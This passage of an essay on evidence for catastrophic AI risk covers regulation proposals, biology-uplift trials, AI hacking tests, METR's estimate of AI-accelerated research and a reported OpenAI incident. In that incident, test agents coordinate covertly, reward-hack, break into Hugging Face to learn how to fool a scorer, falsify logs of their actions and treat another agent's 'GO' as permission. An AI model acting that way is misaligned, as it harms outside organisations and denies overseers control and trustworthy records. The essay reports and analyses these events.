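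Even without proof, the lack of a method for controlling AI is some reason to act. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay in September, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarised in *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki expects AI to be improving itself within a few years and thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences. He also admits that OpenAI's main safety method, monitoring the reasoning that models write down, is becoming less reliable.

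The best reply comes from a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) ("We must not let Silicon Valley's 'AI brakes' talk scare us"), which argues that being unable to explain a system is different from being unable to control it. People still choose the training data and the measure of error that training reduces, and they can switch the training off. Medicine offers many examples, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it worked.

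Doctors could do that safely because aspirin works the same way in a trial as it does at home. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently afterwards. So the reply is strong for a chatbot that people can watch and correct, but much weaker for a very capable agent. But not knowing how to control such an agent is not evidence that it would seek power, and Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking claim still apply.

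The commentary also argues that Pachocki contradicts himself. He wants an automated AI researcher to help solve alignment, even though he can't fully understand such a system. He also calls for a slowdown, yet wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". These are good objections to Pachocki's remedy, but he may still be right about the danger.

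Many others in the industry share Pachocki's view. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. People who work with unreleased models know things that outsiders don't, and the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

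Insiders' admissions are better evidence about the present state of AI than about its future. Amodei's statement that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models describes his own field today, and other researchers could contradict him if he were wrong. His fear that agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is a forecast, and working at an AI company helps less with those. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thinks he tends to exaggerate his forecasts.

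Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the trends, the lack of a control method and the developers' admissions are each twice as likely if AI is a catastrophic danger as if it isn't. If the three were independent, together they would raise a 10% estimate to 47%. But the developers are worried largely because of the trends and the lack of a control method. If their admissions add no further evidence, the estimate rises only to 31%. Both figures depend on the factor of two, which is invented, and a sceptic like Giansiracusa would choose a lower factor.

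### Who holds the evidence

A different objection to waiting, from Casper and colleagues, is that companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it, so a government that refuses to regulate until it has evidence may never get it.

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions that had caused them. They also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a defect could help an opposing lawyer win a lawsuit. A company that follows such advice will have fewer documents about its products' dangers, however serious those dangers are. Olson writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have more recently obscured details of how their models process information, to protect themselves from competitors.

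Companies don't hide everything. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, although another company had been the victim and might have spoken up anyway.

Casper and colleagues also look at who is asking for more evidence. A well-known 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to companies that the article did not disclose and should have. But discounting the article because of those ties is the same argument from motive that Sacks uses against Anthropic, and it is no better at showing who is right.

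*Pitfalls* distinguishes *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, because that will produce the missing evidence.

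They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, having outsiders assess the risks and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, while the United States and Britain had adopted one each. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that covers some of the others.

This largely answers the objection about imagined dangers, since registering a model is a small burden even if the danger turns out not to be real. Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden of outside audits, though a rule that applies only above a certain cost or amount of computing power would spare most start-ups. Casper and colleagues also argue that if these rules led to stricter ones, as some fear, it would be because the information had persuaded policymakers. That is reasonable if policymakers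 can tell a reliable report from a merely alarming one.

The two sides are closer on process rules than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry of models and for incident reporting. The two sides differ more over how long to wait before taking costly measures. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants the largest AI research conference to build agreement among scientists, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. He acknowledges that consensus often comes slowly and wants researchers to pursue it aggressively. But the IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, and at that pace an AI panel's findings would appear after the systems it studied had gone out of use.

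### Tobacco, climate and the ozone layer

Casper and colleagues present three quotations calling for more evidence before acting and ask readers to guess who said each one. The speakers were a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, members of Congress writing about AI in 2024, and a physicist opposing climate action in 1990. The quotations sound alike, but the evidence behind them was very different.

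In 1964, the year before the doctor testified, the US Surgeon General reported that the average male smoker was about nine to ten times as likely as a non-smoker to get lung cancer. The tobacco industry was disputing a harm that researchers had already measured in thousands of people. No one has measured deaths from an AI catastrophe, so someone who says there is little direct evidence for one is not denying comparable evidence.

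The climate comparison is somewhat better. By 1990 scientists had measured rising carbon dioxide for three decades and knew that the world had warmed, but the IPCC said it would probably take another decade or more to detect the human contribution unequivocally. The worst damage was still a prediction, as it is with AI. However, the climate prediction rested on physics that scientists had tested for over a century, and no theory of how AI systems acquire goals has a record like that.

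Casper and colleagues mention the ozone layer only in passing, but the response to its depletion is their best precedent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Governments acted before there was proof, and the danger turned out to be worse than expected. But chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory, and manufacturers had other ways to make spray cans.

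A more general problem with the comparisons is that Casper and colleagues choose cases in which the people asking for more evidence were wrong. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The industry objected, and Congress postponed the ban and required a warning label and more research. Scientists later found that the cancer came from a process in rats that doesn't apply to people, and in 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. The industry was right even though it had a financial motive to object. Congress also did roughly what Casper and colleagues recommend, by making someone collect the evidence.

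### From paperwork to a worldwide halt

People who warn of catastrophic AI risk agree that governments shouldn't wait for proof, but they disagree widely about what governments should do. Soares and Yudkowsky want development halted. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could still prevent extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that people can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

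| Who | What they ask for |
|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Registration, risk assessments, incident reports and other process rules |
| Amodei | Outside testing, government power to block risky training and releases, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| Olson | An end to research on AI that creates its own successors, while companies go on selling existing models |
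| Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause in development until a regulator has written rules |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | A halt to development |

Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they would have to assess the risks whenever they began training or internally using a new frontier model, and give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Another rule would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh explains that it would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities.

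Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the postponement, so he is following his own advice to act before there is proof. Two weeks is probably too short to learn much about a new model, but a company could lose its lead if it were the only one to wait three months. That is a good argument for a law, and Amodei makes it when he says that a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

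Others object that Amodei's proposals go too far or not far enough. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to the Huxiu commentary, a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and international standards would turn the leaders' advantage into law. Olson, like Newport, thinks a company that believes its own warnings should stop its most advanced research.

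Her precedent is a good one. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments, although nobody had shown them to be dangerous. They met in California the following February, agreed on safety rules and resumed most of the work. The authorities relaxed the rules when the feared hazards did not appear. A critic could call this a false alarm, but the halt was narrow, lasted less than a year and delayed very little. The biologists also had no investors waiting to sell shares, and they knew which questions they wanted to answer before starting again.

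AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes a middle position. The group wants governments to control when developers may build AI above a specified capability level. It has published an ambitious international plan, but now thinks starting with rules in one country may be better.

Indirect evidence can justify some of these proposals much more easily than others. It is enough for registration and incident reports, which impose little burden and are easy to repeal. A wait of 60 to 90 days needs more support, though the break-in and the lack of a control method provide a fair amount. A worldwide halt needs either great confidence that superintelligence would be fatal or a strong argument that a much smaller risk justifies it. The halt could never end if no test on a weaker system could show that a superintelligence would be safe, as some who warn of catastrophe believe.

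## What has been shown about dangerous capabilities

Critics who demand direct evidence of dangerous capabilities can now examine some. The evidence is strong in computer security, mixed in biology and hard to check in AI research. The importance of each result depends on what the researchers compared AI with and how many steps remained between their test and real harm.

### Novices in a real laboratory

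The best experiment on AI assistance in biology mostly supports the critics. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Nobody taught the participants how to do this or told them which materials to pick.

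The main test was whether people could complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed all three.

But only nine people succeeded, so the trial would probably have missed an AI that nearly doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With rates as low as the ones they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group succeeding.

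Most of the secondary results slightly favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it makes a fivefold effect very unlikely for the models of that time.

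The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to buy materials or carry out a whole project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants could work only four hours a day and couldn't ask an expert for help. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, but the people who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

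### Novices at a computer

Tests without a laboratory have given very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Like the laboratory trial, the study compared access to AI and the internet with access to the internet alone, and it used models of the same generation.

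Zhang and colleagues report that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. This is a very large uplift, making the novices about three and a half times as accurate. They describe it as 4.16 times as accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, which rose from about 1:19 to nearly 1:5.

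The table puts some of these scores beside the laboratory results.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer: virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Computer: questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Computer: a biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Computer: a long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

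On the virology questions, novices with AI outscored experts, who averaged 22.2% using the internet. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that the novices were better virologists. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full capabilities.

The last row is the most useful for judging marginal risk. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone in that test the published paper the problem was based on, and AI made no clear difference. They suspect that much of AI's value comes from finding the right document, and these participants already had it. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others.

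AI agents can also do some of this work by themselves. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology and programming, the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One older OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. Assembling DNA is far from making a weapon, but a robot could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack.

### Why the results differ

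According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But when novices working in a laboratory could use o3 freely, it helped them little more than a search engine did.

This is partly because experts write the test questions. A question might describe a failed experiment precisely and ask what went wrong, but a novice must first notice that the experiment is failing and work out which details matter. Novices also need physical skills, which are hard to teach through text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

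The models also made mistakes that the novices couldn't catch. On the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Novices with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it but ordered the right things about as often. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also distinguishes gaining knowledge from gaining the ability to use it. Its pilot study, with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, was too small to show whether AI helped.

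Both sets of results could be right even if AI's help with knowledge carries over fully to the laboratory. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of getting the plan right from 30% to 90%, but only 1 in 20 people with a good plan can carry it out. AI would then triple the novice's chance of finishing, from 1.5% to 4.5%. But in groups of about 76 people, about one person would succeed without AI and three or four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

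The trial's models are also more than a year old. Newer models should give wrong DNA sequences less often, and Hong and colleagues mention biology-specific systems that had already reduced such errors by the time they published. People are also getting more practice with AI. Keeping cells free of contamination is still manual work, so that obstacle has probably changed less. I think the trial is good evidence that AI gave novices little help in the summer of 2025, but weak evidence about how much it helps them in December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

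### What Anthropic thinks its models can do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first threshold but not the second.

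Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model the same way as Mythos 5.1, because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

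The CB-1 judgement seems to conflict with the laboratory trial. The participants' inexperience doesn't fully explain the conflict, because about four in five came from science or engineering and so arguably had a basic technical background. Either the newer models are considerably more helpful, or Anthropic is relying on evidence that is a poorer measure of what people can do in a laboratory, or both. A company deciding whether to add safeguards can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist would need to publish a finding, but the safeguards don't prove that a novice has made anything dangerous.

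In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The same research may lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The scientists' use of the models is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish that anyone built a weapon or that AI would have made the difference.

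Even a large uplift wouldn't raise the danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future version of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood that people would cause an outbreak. If the yearly chance were 1% without AI, a doubling would add one percentage point. The doubling is a forecast and the 1% is only an illustration, but an extra 1% chance of a serious epidemic each year would be well worth preventing.

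### A baseline that keeps moving

All these trials compared AI with the internet, but the AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available, to decide whether releasing Beam would add to the danger. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used one model or the other to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Graders checked the plans for 14 things that a workable plan would need, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The plans written with Beam scored lower, so by this test Beam added nothing to what Kimi K3 already offered.

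That is a sensible comparison for a company deciding whether to release one more model. If a more helpful model is already available, withholding Beam protects nobody. But the method can miss a large total increase. Suppose 5% of novices could produce a workable plan using the internet alone, and five successive models each add 3 percentage points. Small trials comparing each model with the one before would probably find no difference, yet with the fifth model 20% of novices could produce a workable plan, four times the share with the internet alone.

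A government that wants to know whether AI has made biological attacks easier should compare the latest models with the internet alone, as Hong and colleagues did. When critics say that a new model adds little marginal risk, their claim depends on which baseline they are using.

### Espionage and the missing evidence

Capabilities are easier to test directly in computer security, because a successful break-in is itself proof of the capability. The disputes are mostly about how much of the work the AI did and how well the target was defended.

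Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers breached a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people intervened at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also invented some login details and presented public information as secret. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

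Many security researchers were unconvinced. Such reports normally include technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so that other organisations can check whether they were victims too. Anthropic published none and didn't name the targets. Others pointed out that the attackers had relied mostly on common hacking tools. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the people behind such studies of frightening the public to get openly available models regulated out of existence.

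The complaint about missing traces was fair. Outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure, and a company that sells both AI and protection against AI has an obvious interest in it. But LeCun's accusation doesn't show that the attack was invented. The use of common tools is a good argument about marginal risk, because it means AI gave the attackers speed and scale more than new methods. Speed and scale still matter a lot to a spy who would otherwise need a team of skilled people for each target.

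Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was more evidence of AI being used in real cyberattacks, including attacks by groups associated with states. That evidence came from the AI companies' own security analyses, so it doesn't fully answer the sceptics.

### Break-ins and tests in 2026

The argument over the espionage report matters less now, because in July 2026 two companies disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems during tests. These incidents showed, without any extrapolation from test scores, that the models could break into real computers. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems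 of three different organisations.

Controlled tests give a better idea of how far AI models' hacking ability goes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. One exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that the exercise would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second within weeks.

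The simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. So the institute could conclude that Mythos was able to take over a small, weakly defended network once it had a way in, but not that it could do the same to a bank with a good security team. But many hospitals, schools and town councils are not well defended, and ransomware criminals often choose such targets.

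Later models are even better at cyber tasks. On 1 September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its strongest model for such tasks and let only vetted users have it without the stricter safeguards. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reported for it. One model's advantage may therefore be widely available very soon, and protection then depends on safeguards. Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

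AI can also find weaknesses that experts had missed. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. RSA is a widely used method for encrypting and signing messages, and its security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one weakness gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many 1024-bit keys at once.

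No search engine could have supplied these results, so the usual argument that AI only repeats what is already on the internet doesn't apply. The practical danger is mainly to people with old equipment that nobody has updated. The US standards agency told federal bodies to stop creating signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013, and websites have long used longer keys. Google DeepMind announced the weaknesses instead of exploiting them, which gives owners a reason to replace the old equipment.

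The risk AI adds has to be judged against what hackers could already do without it. In 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion in damage. Both attacks took skilled teams, so AI adds to the danger mainly by letting more people carry out such attacks, more often. AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and none of these tests measures whether attackers or defenders gain more.

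### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

An AI that speeds up research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to test for them, even though the speedup itself harms no one. The eight-week laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. If AI improves faster, the results of such trials will be more out of date when they are published.

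The main evidence is METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear right answer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR used an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmark scores, and found that it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

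Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or other companies might tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that it is unclear how well results on tidy tasks apply to messier work. He still considers the main finding significant, and I agree, though I would treat "twice as fast" as the middle of a wide range.

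METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If the 80% figure is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI was not yet making very important contributions on its own to the central parts of training.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies about a tenfold increase in the effective amount of research work. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the search for methods, she estimates, that search must go two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. The search depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, so if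 computing power grows no faster than before, the effective amount of work must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to support Cotra. But METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Cotra's answer also depends heavily on giving researchers' work and computing power equal weight. If researchers' work mattered twice as much, a threefold speed-up would need only about five times as much work instead of nine times.

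### What the redactions do to METR's estimate

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, which is plausible because details of how a company improves its models would be valuable to competitors. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

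The public can check part of the claim without METR. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and not to AI doing research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Only the unreleased models rule that out. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration.

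Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR on the most important part of the claim. It took no payment from Anthropic, and its staff spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also depends on companies for access, and admits that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access.

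METR contradicted its host, Anthropic, which is reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

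In September, Anthropic still wrote that its measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

This makes METR's estimate much better evidence than a company's boast, but weaker than a result anyone can check. A court may accept documents the public can't see, but it normally lets the other side's lawyers read them. No critic of these claims has had that chance. Letting a sceptic such as Newport or Giansiracusa see the same evidence, under the same promise of secrecy, would help settle the matter more than another summary would. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, which could achieve much the same thing.

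In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, although it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Capability, harm and extinction

There is now direct evidence that AI models have dangerous capabilities, so the critics' blanket claim that none exists is out of date. Models have broken into the systems of real organisations and can take over a simulated company network, and someone could use those abilities to cause severe harm. A narrower version of the critics' claim still holds in biology. AI clearly helps novices answer difficult questions about viruses, but the largest laboratory trial did not show that it helps them make a virus.

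The critics' case is stronger if they mean harm that has already happened. The espionage campaign and the break-ins were crimes or serious failures, but nobody has reported a death from them, and NotPetya, which did not use AI, did far more damage. There is no public record of a biological attack that AI made possible.

None of these experiments tests a route to extinction. Even if a model could take over every weakly defended network in the world, Marcus's question about how everyone dies would remain unanswered.

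## What misbehaviour by AI systems shows

A model's ability to break into a server does damage only if a person uses it or the model uses it unasked. Warnings about loss of control concern models acting unasked, and until 2026 most of the evidence for this came from staged experiments. That year, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers, giving both sides a real incident to debate.

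### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking problems. To solve one, an AI agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the problems had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some may be impossible. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its products have, but intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

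Agents stuck on the hardest problems began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that they were supposed to use only for installing software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems.

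In July, OpenAI thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, Palmer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*. Wijk and colleagues found a different motive in the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. Within hours, the agents had discovered how to produce the hidden text for any problem. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

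OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Most of the dates below come from its own account. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported the probing in May, and *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) traced how long the models kept running afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
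|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access; agents are already probing Hugging Face |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they decide not to stop the test |
| 4–8 July | The agents' traffic crashes the internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing, and the agents set up a new message board |
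| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed login details and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own models, which have also broken into part of its own network, and it says so publicly |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one last copy of a model still running |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

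The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

More cases came out in September. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed that a swarm of its agents had earlier hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Later that month OpenAI told dozens of third parties that its models had affected them, for example by getting around their security controls or posting on their websites. It also admitted that agents had put 53 images from users on image-hosting sites (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).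 OpenAI still considers Hugging Face the worst case, but it has about 50 petabytes of data to search.

On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed executives months before the break-in to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to the passage that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

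### The break-in as a warning shot

Nate Soares told the Associated Press in July that people should take the break-in as a warning shot "to not make [AI systems] smarter", ABC News reported. OpenAI also calls the break-in a warning shot, but concludes that the company needs better safeguards and should slow down if those safeguards fall behind. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this might be the last such warning.

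If Soares is right, the fault lies in how companies train their models, and the hacking test only exposed it. Similar behaviour should then appear at other companies and in other kinds of work, and become more serious as models improve. Evidence so far supports the first prediction. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during testing. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

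OpenAI also found evidence that training had encouraged the behaviour. In one case it asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent exploited a flaw to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. Developers call this *reward hacking*, scoring well in a way they did not intend. During a training run that helped produce the research model, agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often. This supports an important part of the theory behind the warnings, that a model can learn to pursue whatever its training happened to reward.

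The agents knew the rules but broke in anyway. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is worrying because investigators depend on those records.

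But the agents' aim was to pass a test. Some did start collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group, whether or not these helped with their own problems. That is some evidence for what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, but it falls far short of an attempt to disempower humanity. Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

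Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to have human vices rather than alien ones, and they could cite the incident as evidence. Cheating on an exam, covering it up and going along with the group are all very human vices. That isn't very reassuring, since the agents still broke into another company.

### The break-in as poor containment

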